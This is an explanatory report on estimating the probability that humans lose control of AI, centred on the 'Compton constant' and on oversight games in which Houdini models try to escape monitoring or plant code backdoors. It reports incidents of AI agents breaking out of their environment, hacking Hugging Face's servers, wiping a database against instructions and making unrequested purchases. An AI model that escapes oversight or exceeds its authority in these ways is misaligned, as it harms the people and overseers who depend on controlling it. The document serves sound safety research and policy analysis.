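# Numerical limits on the probability of losing control of AI, and statistical rules for continuing or stopping

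## The decision and the argument for putting a number on it

Companies that build the most capable AI systems tend to use more computation, data or training for each new system than for the last, which tends to make it more capable. Engineers call this scaling. Some researchers fear that a system far more capable than today's could permanently escape human control. A few of them propose that a developer should calculate the probability of that outcome before each scaling step, and proceed only if it is below a bound set beforehand. In 2025, Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark named one version of this figure the Compton constant. It is the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent AI, meaning a system far better than people at any cognitive work.

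The proposal is modeled on practice in older industries. Nuclear engineers have calculated the odds of severe accidents since the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how that study broke a reactor failure into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them. Most of the dispute is about whether anyone can credibly do the same for AI.

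### What the developer has to decide

A developer that has trained an AI system must choose whether to train a stronger one. It faces this choice repeatedly, because it can stop to test its system between training runs or partway through one. A checkpoint is any point where the developer tests the system and then decides whether to continue. (Engineers also use the word for a saved copy of the model.) The developer can test only the system it has, but the decision is about a system that doesn't exist yet, or exists only in part, so even perfect tests would leave something to infer about the later system.

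Developers already have to decide whether to continue or stop training. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet, and resumed on 1 October once it had tightened its security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Neither article includes a probability of losing control among the company's reasons.

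The developer wants to avoid loss of control. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, uses the term for scenarios in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control and people have no clear path to regaining it. This might happen passively, if people hand over more and more control until they cannot take it back, or actively, if the systems, pursuing goals of their own, undermine the measures meant to control them.

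The condition about regaining control matters because people also use "loss of control" more loosely. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, said some 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". The best known is the break-in of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. On the narrower definition, an incident that people end is not a loss of control, and by that standard a loss of control has never happened. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted in The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, finds early signs of some of the relevant capabilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. It calls the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous".

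A developer can decide case by case whether to continue, or it can adopt a go/no-go rule by writing down, before the results arrive, which evidence will permit the next step and which will forbid it. With either approach, it can wrongly continue or wrongly stop.

| | The system is in fact safe | The system is in fact unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| The developer continues | Correct | False go |
| The developer stops | False stop | Correct |

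A developer can avoid every false go by never training another system, or every false stop by ignoring its tests, but only by making the other error every time it can occur. A useful rule has to use evidence to distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones, and that evidence may come late. Song and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", a term they take from the International AI Safety Report. Early precautions can turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, while waiting for clear evidence can leave society unprepared or even make precautions impossible.

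### Limits on capability and limits on risk

A go/no-go rule compares a quantity with a limit. If the quantity is what the system can do, the limit is a capability threshold. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers across the industry commit to common capability thresholds, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that he did not specify the first limit.

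Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each successive piece of a text. A model has a perplexity of 8 if the probabilities it gives to the correct next pieces have a geometric mean of one in eight. This is roughly equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely continuations each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum allowed perplexity.

A risk threshold, by contrast, limits the probability of a harm, or its probability and severity together. As a hypothetical example, a developer might promise to train a system only if the chance of people losing control of it within ten years is below one in ten thousand. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Koessler and colleagues argued in 2024 for defining thresholds mainly by likelihood and impact.

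A limit on capability and a limit on risk can give different results. Two systems with the same perplexity may carry very different risks if one works in a closely monitored, sealed environment and the other has unrestricted access to the internet. Jackson and colleagues describe capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves, because harm also depends on who uses a system and how vulnerable its surroundings are. Capability tests show whether a system can do something, but not how likely serious harm is or whether the safeguards are in proportion to it.

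Developers nonetheless have good reason to prefer capability thresholds, since they can already measure capabilities. Raman and colleagues point out that estimates of rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions. Such estimates may also give a very broad range of plausible values, whereas a rule needs a specific cutoff. But Raman and colleagues also observe that capability thresholds include an implicit tolerance for risk. Whoever chooses the capability at which development must stop has judged the danger below that point acceptable. A numerical rule is appealing partly because it would make that judgement explicit.

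### Frequencies and degrees of belief

People mean at least two things by "probability". One is an observed frequency. If an airline records three engine failures in 300,000 flights, it can report a rate of one in 100,000, and anyone with the records can check the calculation. The other is a degree of belief, which is how confident a person is in a claim given what they know. Someone who gives a claim a 10% probability is as confident in it as they would be of drawing a red ball blindly from an urn of 100 balls, ten of which are red.

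Degrees of belief are not arbitrary, because they must be consistent and can be tested for calibration. To be consistent, a person who gives an event a 10% probability must give a 90% probability to its not happening. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give 10% should happen. Testing this requires many forecasts with known outcomes, so for a single unprecedented event, a critic can look only at the forecaster's record on other questions.

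A probability for losing control of AI has to be a degree of belief, because there are no past cases to count and nobody could run a series of trials to produce some. In *We're all going to die?*, the political scientist who writes as hegemon uses his field's similar distinction between risk, where the distribution is known, and uncertainty, where nobody has the cases from which to build one. He places existential threats under uncertainty. He does not object to putting a percentage on them, provided that everyone takes it as subjective confidence, but he writes that treating it like lottery odds creates "an illusion of precision".

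The figures in the news are all personal estimates. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at 10%, as The Korea Times reports. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% within one year, and at close to 50% over three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). The estimates are useful because they show how worried informed people are, but a developer that wants to act on a number will also want to know how someone arrived at it.

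Suppose, with invented figures, that people lose control of a certain system only if three things happen. The system tries to evade its monitors (a 10% chance), the monitors miss the attempt (2%), and people then fail to recover the situation (50%). Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the probability of all three is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. Engineers could base the second figure on a measured frequency by staging a thousand evasions and counting how many the monitors miss. For the first and third, they have no such count, or at most one from milder situations that somebody must judge to be similar enough. The product is therefore still a degree of belief, even though a measured frequency went into it. But the calculation lets a critic see the steps, dispute one of them and work out how much the answer changes.

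### Five premises

The mathematician Gowers (2026) reasons in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. (This is correct if he means 0.1 percentage points, since eight million is about a thousandth of everyone alive.) Extinction is a narrower event than loss of control, but the same reasoning applies. A developer that has a probability, rather than just the word "dangerous", can compare the danger that a delay removes with the benefits that it postpones. Jackson and colleagues add that numbers would let people compare one risk with another, judge how much a safeguard achieves, and enforce limits consistently. If the developer publishes a bound in advance, it is also harder to move once the results are in and a great deal of money has gone into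 the next run.

In symbols, the rule is that the developer goes ahead only if

P(L | E, go) < b

where L is loss of control within a stated period, E is all the evidence up to the checkpoint, "go" means that the developer does train the next system, and b is the bound. The argument that developers ought to follow this rule, and can, rests on five premises. It needs all of them. Someone who rejects one may still think that developers should slow down, or that they should obey capability thresholds, but will need a different argument for it.

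1. *It is possible to define the event so that its probability means one thing.* Two assessors must have the same outcome in mind, over the same period and under the same conditions. Otherwise one may report 1% and the other 10% without disagreeing about anything. Christiano's two figures differ by a factor of about five, and what separates them is a longer period and an assumption about what AI companies will do.

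2. *Someone can justify a tolerable bound.* Any value of b above zero accepts some chance of disaster. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes, grants that people can never reduce risks "to precisely zero" and holds that the right choices can make them "very small". The rule needs a figure in place of "very small". It also needs a reason for choosing that figure over one ten times higher or lower, and the reason has to hold for people who would bear the risk without having had a say in it.

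3. *Tests show how the system behaves when failure would matter.* A developer tests its system in conditions where a failure does little lasting damage, precisely because it does not want the damage. The probability in the rule concerns conditions where the damage could be permanent. So behaviour in the first setting has to be a good guide to behaviour in the second, even for a system capable enough to tell the two apart.

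4. *The chance that the calculation is wrong is small compared with the bound.* Say that the bound is one in a million and the calculation comes out at one in ten million, comfortably below it. If there is also one chance in a hundred that the reasoning contains a serious mistake, the comfortable margin means much less than it seems to. Strictly, what has to be small is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the chance of losing control if there is one.

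5. *Whoever calculates the number will report it truthfully, and will stop when it is too high.* The developer holds most of the evidence and also has the most to lose by stopping. OpenAI itself cited the competitive cost of its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). An outside assessor could do the calculation instead, but would depend on the developer for access to the system, and the developer would still have to act on the answer.

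## The Compton constant and its calculation from oversight games

There are no past losses of control to count, so a developer that wants to calculate the probability must use other data. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues at MIT, April 2025, revised October 2025) uses games between AI models. The researchers had weaker models try to keep stronger ones in check, counted how often this worked, and fitted a formula to extend the results to models stronger than any they tested.

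### What the constant measures

The Compton constant is the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent AI. It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who, in a story that Engels and colleagues call apocryphal, estimated the odds that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

The word "constant" is a little misleading, because the chance of losing control of an AI system depends on who oversees it, what tools they have, and what the system can reach. Two companies could have different Compton constants for equally capable systems, and either could lower its own by overseeing its system better.

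The paper also describes the constant more narrowly, as the risk of failure in one instance of a particular kind of supervision. This differs from loss of control, because people might recover after supervision fails once, and they might also lose control passively without any single failure of supervision. The games apply only to the narrower event and don't specify a time period for it, although the paper converts the risk into a half-life of control for supervision that repeats at regular intervals.

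Max Tegmark, the physicist among the four, took the idea to the press in May 2025. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) quotes him as saying that companies building superintelligence need to calculate the constant, and that "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". He argued that a consensus among several companies' calculations would create the "political will" for global safety regimes. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, had already called in 2023 for a pause in building powerful AI, so he wanted the number mainly to influence other people.

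A rough number may be enough to persuade governments to start negotiating, but a go/no-go rule for training a developer's next system needs one accurate enough to fall on the correct side of the bound. Both uses need a method that people with different opinions would accept, and opinions differ widely. Engels and colleagues cite three views of the probability: negligible (Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist), 10% to 20% (Amodei), and high enough to make loss of control the default outcome (Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks).

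### How a gap in ratings becomes a probability

Scalable oversight means using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones, in the hope that people could then control systems too capable for them to check directly. Engels and colleagues model it as a game between two players, called the Guard and Houdini. The Guard, usually the less capable player, tries to keep Houdini under supervision, and Houdini wins if it defeats that supervision.

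They rate the players with the Elo system, which chess organisations use. Only the difference between two Elo ratings means anything. If G is the Guard's rating and H is Houdini's, the probability that the Guard wins is

p(G, H) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

When the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini is rated 200 points higher, the Guard has a 24% chance of winning. At 400 points, the odds are ten to one against the Guard, so it should win about 9% of games.

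To get the ratings, the researchers had the models play one another in both roles and recorded how often each Guard beat each Houdini. They then chose the ratings that best predicted those results. They gave each model two ratings in every game, one for each role, because a model that is good at catching an opponent may not be as good at escaping one.

These ratings describe only the models that played. To say anything about a stronger model, the researchers needed a link between skill in a game and ability in general. As their measure of general ability, they took each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. They then supposed that skill in a game depends on general ability *g* in this way:

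E(g) = E₀ + α × (max(0, g − g₁) − max(0, g − g₂))

Below a general ability of g₁, a model cannot really play the game, and its rating stays at a floor, E₀. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points to its game rating. Above g₂, the model already plays as well as the game allows, so its rating stays at a ceiling.

The researchers checked this shape on a game unrelated to oversight. Two players take turns counting upwards from 1, each saying between one and four numbers per turn, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying "1" and then ending later turns on 6, 11, 16 and 21. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played one another. All three parts of the function appeared in the results: the weakest models often broke the rules, the middling ones improved roughly in line with their general rating, and the strongest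 played perfectly and stopped improving. A few weak models did better or worse than the function predicted, which the researchers attributed to flaws in the chatbot ratings.

### Overseeing in several steps

If the target system is far more capable than the Guard, a developer might supervise it through intermediate systems, a method Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. The Guard first oversees a system somewhat stronger than itself. If this oversight succeeds, the developer trusts that system and makes it the Guard over a stronger one. The developer repeats this step until a Guard oversees the target.

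Let Δ be the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the target, and divide it into *n* equal steps. Let *a* be the number of points a Guard's game rating gains for each point of general ability, and *c* the same slope for Houdinis. On the sloping part of the function, the ratings of the two players at step *i* are then

Gᵢ = G₁ + a(i − 1)Δ/n and Hᵢ = Hₙ − c(n − i)Δ/n

Here G₁ is the first Guard's rating in the game and Hₙ is the target's. The whole chain succeeds only if every Guard wins, so its probability of success is the product

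P(n) = p(G₁, H₁) × p(G₂, H₂) × … × p(Gₙ, Hₙ)

The developer is free to choose the number of steps, and would choose the best one:

best n = arg max P(n)

"Arg max" means the value of *n* that makes P(n) largest. The researchers found it by computing P(n) for every *n* up to 20, and for larger *n* if P(n) was still rising. The risk of failure is one minus the largest P(n).

More steps have two opposite effects. Each Guard faces an opponent closer to its own ability, which raises its chance of winning, but more Guards have to win. A worked example shows when the trade is worthwhile. Suppose both slopes are 1 and the target is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability. If D is the gap between their ratings in the game, the gap at every step is D − Δ + Δ/n, and the formula reduces to

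P(n) = (1 + 10^((D − Δ + Δ/n)/400))^(−n)

| Steps | D = 0: chance at each step | D = 0: whole chain | D = 400: chance at each step | D = 400: whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

With D = 0, the first Guard is as good at the game as the target, even though the target is 400 points more capable in general. The game must therefore strongly favourGuards, since a Guard with the target's general ability would be 400 points better at it than the target. Using two steps, with an intermediate system, raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.58, because the intermediate system is a weaker opponent than the target and, once trusted, a stronger Guard than the first. Adding a third step lowers the chance of success.

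With D = 400, two systems of equal general ability are evenly matched. Each Guard in the chain faces a more capable opponent and is therefore more likely to lose than to win, so extra steps only add chances to lose. The paper proves that one step is always best when D equals Δ, so the highest achievable probability here is 0.09.

For a game that hugely favours the Guard, the best number of steps approaches Δ × ln(10)/400, which is about 2.3 for a gap Δ of 400 and 8.6 for a gap of 1,500. In some of the researchers' numerical examples, nesting raises the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%. Whether nesting helps depends on the slopes and the starting gap, which the researchers had to get from actual games.

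### Results from four games

The experiments ran from February to April 2025 and used 14 models and four games. The weakest model, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2, had a chatbot rating of 1103, and the strongest, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, had 1377.

In Mafia, a party game, five villagers, who are the Guards, try to identify one hidden opponent by discussion and vote. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the Guard is a judge who must pick the correct answer without seeing the text it is based on. In Backdoor Code, Houdini adds a hidden flaw to a working program, and the Guard inspects the program and decides whether it contains one. In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape a fictional company's control, another plays the system monitoring it, and a narrator, also a language model, decides what happens. Each pair of models played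 50 wargames. The researchers excluded Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, from Wargames because it often refused to play.

They then fitted lines to the ratings and used the equations to estimate how likely oversight is to succeed when the gap in general ability is 400 and the number of steps is optimal.

| Game | Change in game rating as general ability rises | Oversight succeeds | Oversight fails |
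|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both roles improve, the Guard faster | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Debate | The Guard improves, Houdini hardly changes | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Backdoor Code | Both roles improve, Houdini faster | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Wargames | Both roles improve, the Guard faster | 9.4% | 90.6% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but its 51.7% is barely above the 50% that a judge would get by tossing a coin. The paper points out that a player acting at random would almost never win the other three games. Debate's success rate therefore has a different baseline from the others, and it gives little reason to think that debate would keep a much stronger system under control.

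The chance of success generally falls as the gap widens. The four games support this result best, since it does not rest on any one of them. It gives a developer a reason to use the strongest overseer it can trust, but narrowing the gap would not be enough to make failure rare. In a game that favors neither side, the formula gives a Guard only a 50% chance against a Houdini of equal ability. For a single step to fail less than 1% of the time, the Guard would have to be about 800 points ahead in the game.

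### The origin of the 90% figure

The Guardian reports that Tegmark carried out calculations akin to Compton's and found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The article also describes the MIT paper but does not show how he reached the figure. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* repeats the figure as the result of "similar calculations". The paper does not give a value of the Compton constant for superintelligence, though a reader could easily mistake the 90% for one.

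The origin of the figure remains unclear, although several numbers close to 90% follow from the paper. The failure rate is 90.6% in Wargames and 90.0% in Backdoor Code. Without any experiment, the Elo formula gives a Houdini that is 400 points ahead in a game a 90.9% chance of winning. Wargames is the most likely source of the three, because it is about an AI system escaping from the company that built it, but a numerical match is weak evidence when there are three candidates. Tegmark had also put his probability of an AI catastrophe above 90% on 30 April 2025, ten days before the article appeared, and "above 90%" sounds more like a judgement than the output of a formula.

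Even if the 90% figure does come from Wargames, it measures something narrower than the existential threat described in news reports. It is the estimated chance that a model 400 points more capable than its first overseer, and instructed to escape, defeats a chain of overseers in a simulated story. Estimating the existential threat also requires at least the probability that a real system would try to escape and the probability that people could not reverse its escape. If those were, say, 30% and 50%, the 90.6% would become 0.906 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 14%. These two figures are invented, and the games cannot determine the real ones. Someone who thinks that a superintelligent system would almost certainly try to escape, and that nobody could stop it afterwards, would remain close to 90%.

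### How well the games represent the world

The researchers told every Houdini to oppose its Guard, so their results show what happens if a system tries to escape, but not how likely it is to try. A developer could include that probability, as in the calculation above, but would need evidence for it from elsewhere.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that instructions may also produce a poor imitation of a system that really wants to escape. They would have preferred to train models to behave adversarially over time, but they could not retrain many of the models because they were proprietary. A model trained for the purpose might defeat its Guards more often than one acting a part, in which case the published success rates for oversight are too high. But the Guards were also only following instructions, and a company could give a real overseer records of the system's activity, control over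 its permissions and human help, which might make oversight succeed more often than it did in the games. Nobody can tell from these experiments which effect is larger.

Wargames is the closest of the four to the event that people fear, but it has the weakest connection to anything physical. The players submit plans, and the narrator decides whether they work, under instructions to follow the plans faithfully and give the better player a clear advantage, regardless of fairness. A win for Houdini means that a language model judged Houdini's plan to be the better one. Against a real computer network, the same plan might fail because of an obstacle, or succeed through a weakness, that neither the players nor the narrator took into account. A different narrator, or the same one with different instructions, could change the win rates even if the players stayed the same.

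Backdoor Code has a firmer test, since the researchers could run the altered programs and see whether they worked. However, their closer analysis makes the result harder to extend to stronger models. More capable models produced more working flaws, but the Guard was no more likely to miss a working flaw written by a more capable model. Houdini's rating therefore rose because fewer of its attempts failed for ordinary programming reasons. That improvement has a limit, because the most a model can do is produce a working flaw on every attempt. If stronger models never learned to hide their flaws better, Houdini's rating would level off, and the line that the researchers extended to get 10.0% would be too steep. The line could be too shallow if stronger models did learn this.

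The researchers' theory allows for such ceilings, but their estimates at a gap of 400 assume that no rating levels off. Their 14 models span only 274 points, so even if the first Guard were the weakest of them, the target would lie 126 points above the strongest. If the first Guard were the strongest, the entire calculation would concern untested models. The lines also predate the systems that now worry people most, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and contain no data on them.

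Small errors in a fitted slope can become large errors in prediction when the line is extended. Suppose the players in a single step of oversight would be evenly matched if both had the first Guard's level of ability. If Houdini's slope is 1, a gap of 400 gives the Guard a 9% chance of winning. A slope of 0.75 gives 15%, and a slope of 1.25 gives 5%. At a gap of 1,000, slopes of 0.75 and 1.25 give about 1.32% and 0.075%, which differ by a factor of nearly 18. The researchers report their success rates to a tenth of a percentage point, but with 50 games between one pair of models, a win rate of 10% has a standard error of about four percentage points. Fitting a line through many pairs reduces this sampling error but does not show that the relationship stays linear outside the data.

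Another problem is that superintelligence has no known chatbot rating. A 400-point lead on Chatbot Arena means that voters should prefer the higher-rated model's answers about ten times in eleven, not that the model is better than people at any cognitive work. Calculating the Compton constant would first require deciding how many points separate a superintelligent system from its overseer, and the four games provide no evidence about that. Engels and colleagues also note, in connection with the counting game, that some models may be rated highly because people like the style of their answers, though they consider the ratings a reasonably reliable, if imperfect, measure of general ability.

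Multiplying the chances of success at successive steps of nested oversight is correct only if the steps are independent, or if each chance already takes account of what happened earlier. In the two-step example above, each Guard had a 76% chance, and the product was 58%. The chain would succeed 76% of the time if both Guards had the same weakness and always failed together, but only 52% of the time if they never failed together. The researchers tested single steps, not chains, and they write that dependence between steps could make errors compound or shrink.

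That range still assumes the 76% holds at the second step. In nested oversight, the second Guard is the system that the first one has just overseen. If it behaved well only because it was being watched, the developer would be giving an unreliable system authority over a stronger one. A win at the first step would then lower the chance of real control at the second, possibly far below 52%. The formula assumes that a Houdini that loses one game becomes a fully trustworthy Guard in the next, which the experiments did not test.

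The largest visible uncertainty comes from the choice of game. With the same general gap and the same equations, the estimated risk of failure ranges from 48.3% in Debate to 90.6% in Wargames. Two companies could both follow the method honestly and report very different constants because one tested judges and the other tested monitors. They would need to agree on the game before they could reach the consensus Tegmark hopes for. A developer that wanted permission to continue would also have a reason to favour the game with the lowest risk.

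Engels and colleagues describe their work as a "first small step" and do not claim to have measured the Compton constant. They call their games simplified and say the most important next task is to try the framework in more realistic settings, including the training methods that companies actually use and experiments in which one AI system supervises another. They argue that the result in such settings would serve as an estimate of the probability of escape. This is a fair defence of the research. The equations make explicit the assumptions that a bare percentage hides, and anyone who doubts a slope can measure it again. More realistic games could also improve the evidence on how well a Guard performs, but they would not by themselves supply either the probability that a system tries to escape or a rating for superintelligence.

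A developer could more easily use the method to justify stopping than continuing. If realistic games kept producing failure rates near one half or above, the exact figure would hardly matter, because the risk would exceed any plausible bound. To justify continuing, the developer would need a very low figure. By the Elo formula, a failure rate of one in ten thousand requires a Guard 1,600 points ahead of its opponent. In a test of 50 games, that Guard would almost certainly win every game, as it would if the true failure rate were one in a thousand or one in a million. The reported figure would therefore depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

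## Which event, over what period, and how low a bound

The oversight games give the probability that supervision fails once, without specifying a period, so the result cannot be compared with a bound. To interpret such a figure, a reader needs to know which event it refers to, whether it covers one system, one year or every system anyone will ever build, and which safeguards the assessor assumed.

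### Degrees of losing control

Published definitions of loss of control differ in how severe the failure must be. A bill introduced in 2025 by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal requires only that an AI system behave contrary to its instructions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus require that people have no clear path to regaining control.

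*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares these definitions and points out that the European wording, taken literally, covers incidents that have already happened. For example, a coding agent wiped a production database after being explicitly told to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator bought something for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option. If these count, the probability of losing control next year is practically 100%, and a rule with any useful bound would forbid everything.

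Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to separate such mishaps from disasters, and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four definitions. Only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic damage. They ranked these by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). They distinguish three degrees.

| Degree | Harm | Can people contain it? | Concrete scenarios |
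|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some damage or inconvenience, below about $1.4 billion | Yes, fairly easily | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Yes, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent, such as human extinction | No | 4 |

Stix and colleagues based the $1.4 billion line on a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. They adjusted that figure for inflation. The same assessment used $100 million for earthquakes and floods, so the line could reasonably have been about ten times lower. The scenarios don't help choose between the two, because even the least expensive costs $30 billion. Stix and colleagues say they intend their boundaries as aids to intuition rather than exact limits.

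A more serious difficulty is that they use one estimate of economic damage to measure both severity and persistence. Every event therefore falls on a diagonal line, and the graph cannot show a permanent event that does little economic damage. An agent that copies itself onto thousands of computers, resists every attempt to remove it, and does little except use electricity would count as a deviation, although nobody controls it or knows how to regain control. An AI trading system that loses $5 billion in an hour before its owner unplugs it would count as more than a deviation, although the owner quickly regained control. For a go/no-go rule, persistence matters more than economic damage, because it determines whether a developer can correct a mistaken decision to proceed.

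### Power taken and power handed over

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) argues that superhuman AI would either take power or be granted it by people, rather than give people power. Control would probably be lost on a particular day if a system took power, but there may be no such day if people hand power over. For example, a hospital might let an AI system allocate beds because it does so better than the staff, a ministry might let one draft its budget, and a grid operator might stop training engineers to run the network by hand. Each institution could reverse its own decision, at least at first, but perhaps they could not all do so together.

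Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", since it may be hard to say when control ended. But they leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain, which means their scenarios can't be used to estimate how likely disempowerment is. An assessor who adopts their scope will get a lower probability than one who includes the gradual ceding of control, even if the two agree about every possible attack.

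Including loss of control through dependence on AI requires a test that can come out yes or no on a given date. One condition might be that no government could switch the systems off within a year without essential services collapsing. Operators can check part of this by practising without AI for a day and recording what breaks. The test also needs a second condition, that the systems make important decisions people cannot overrule, because electricity would meet the first and few people would say we have lost control to it.

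Writers also disagree about whether the outcome has to be bad. Stix and colleagues consider only harmful outcomes. Aguirre thinks superintelligent AI might treat people well, but that the future would still belong to it. He would count a benevolent AI government that people could not remove as a loss of control, while Stix and colleagues would not.

### An agent that escapes for four days

Suppose an AI agent breaks out of its test environment and copies itself to outside servers. After four days, engineers have shut down every copy they can find, and the damage comes to $20 million. Whether this counts as losing control depends on the definition.

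| Definition | Loss of control? |
|---|---|
| The Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes, because the agent went beyond its intended scope |
| The European code, taken literally | Yes, for four days |
| The European code, as Stix and colleagues interpret it | No, because the damage was too small |
| The International AI Safety Report | No, if there was a clear path to regaining control |
| A single failure of supervision, as in the oversight games | Yes |

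Whether the escape counts as a loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's definition depends on when one judges it. On the second day, the engineers may not have known how many copies existed or who owned the servers, so they may have had no clear path to regaining control. By the fifth day the path was clear, because they had already regained control. A forecast therefore needs a fixed moment of judgement, such as 30 days after someone first detects the escape.

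Even then, "every copy they can find" leaves a gap, because one copy could survive undetected and the event would have happened without anyone knowing. Counting every suspected copy as a loss of control would produce many false alarms, but if only confirmed copies counted, developers would have an incentive to search less thoroughly.

An escape that ends after four days probably shouldn't count as the event that the rule is meant to prevent, but it should still change the developer's decision. In the rule, P(L | E, go) < b, such an escape belongs in E, the evidence, and not in L, the loss of control. A developer that leaves its probability of L unchanged because the escape wasn't a loss of control is ignoring evidence. Stix and colleagues similarly write that some contained deviations may be early warnings of worse ones.

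### One system, one year or every system to come

A risk that seems small for one system may not be small for a long series of them. Engels and colleagues show this with a short calculation. Suppose that a developer takes a risky step at regular intervals of length τ, that each step has the same probability p of causing a permanent loss of control, and that the steps are independent. The probability that people still have control after time t is

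P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

The control half-life is the time at which this probability has fallen to one half. Setting P(t) equal to 1/2 and taking logarithms gives

half-life = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

With one risky step every six months, the results are as follows.

| Risk per step | Control half-life | Chance of losing control within 10 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 years | 88% | Almost 100% |
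| 1% | 34 years | 18% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 346 years | 2% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 3,465 years | 0.2% | 2% |

For small risks the half-life is about 0.69 × τ/p, where τ is the time between steps and p is the risk per step. Making each step ten times safer therefore multiplies the half-life by ten, as does taking steps a tenth as often, provided that the steps don't become larger. A developer that merges ten modest increases in computation into one large increase lengthens τ but very likely raises p too.

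The calculation also converts a limit for a century into a limit for one step. To keep the total risk below 1% over 200 steps, each step must carry a risk of no more than about one in 20,000. If five companies each take a step every six months, the limit falls to about one in 100,000 per step. A company that sets its own bound without considering the others can stay within that bound while the industry as a whole exceeds the total the company had in mind.

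If every step carries the same risk of losing control, however small, the probability of still having control approaches zero as the number of steps grows. It stays well above zero only if the risk per step keeps falling fast enough. For example, if the first step carries a 1% risk and each later step carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk never reaches 2%. Stix and colleagues argue that society is highly unlikely to avoid a threat of this kind indefinitely, because ordinary malfunctions would still occur even if researchers learned to give AI systems the right goals.

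The half-life formula assumes that the steps are independent and that p is the same at each one, like the chance of rolling a particular number on a die. This assumption should be questioned more often than it is. A probability of losing control is a degree of belief, and part of the doubt may concern a fact that does not change from step to step. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the current training method is fatally flawed, in which case the first step leads to disaster, and a 99% chance that it is sound, in which case no step does. The risk is then 1% for both the first step and the whole century, rather than the 87% in the table, because surviving the first step would show that the method is sound.

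Neither extreme is very plausible for AI, since later systems will be more capable than earlier ones and may fail in new ways. But two assessors who agree on 1% for the next system can differ by a factor of 87 in their estimates for the century, and a bound on the next system alone would not reveal that disagreement.

Some ways of assessing one system at a time hide how risk accumulates. Raman and colleagues warn against judging a new model only by how much risk it adds beyond that of existing models. If each generation is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the risk can reach nearly seven times its original level after twenty increases, even though no single increase looks alarming.

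Comparing the risk of continuing with the risk of stopping still has some merit. Suppose that rival companies will carry on whatever this developer does, and that the chance of people losing control of AI is 5% if it stops and 5.1% if it continues. An absolute bound of 1% would require it to stop, which would remove only about a fiftieth of the risk. A bound on the increase might allow it to continue, but would allow each of its rivals to continue too. The absolute bound suits a government that can stop all of them at once better.

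### Which safeguards the figure assumes

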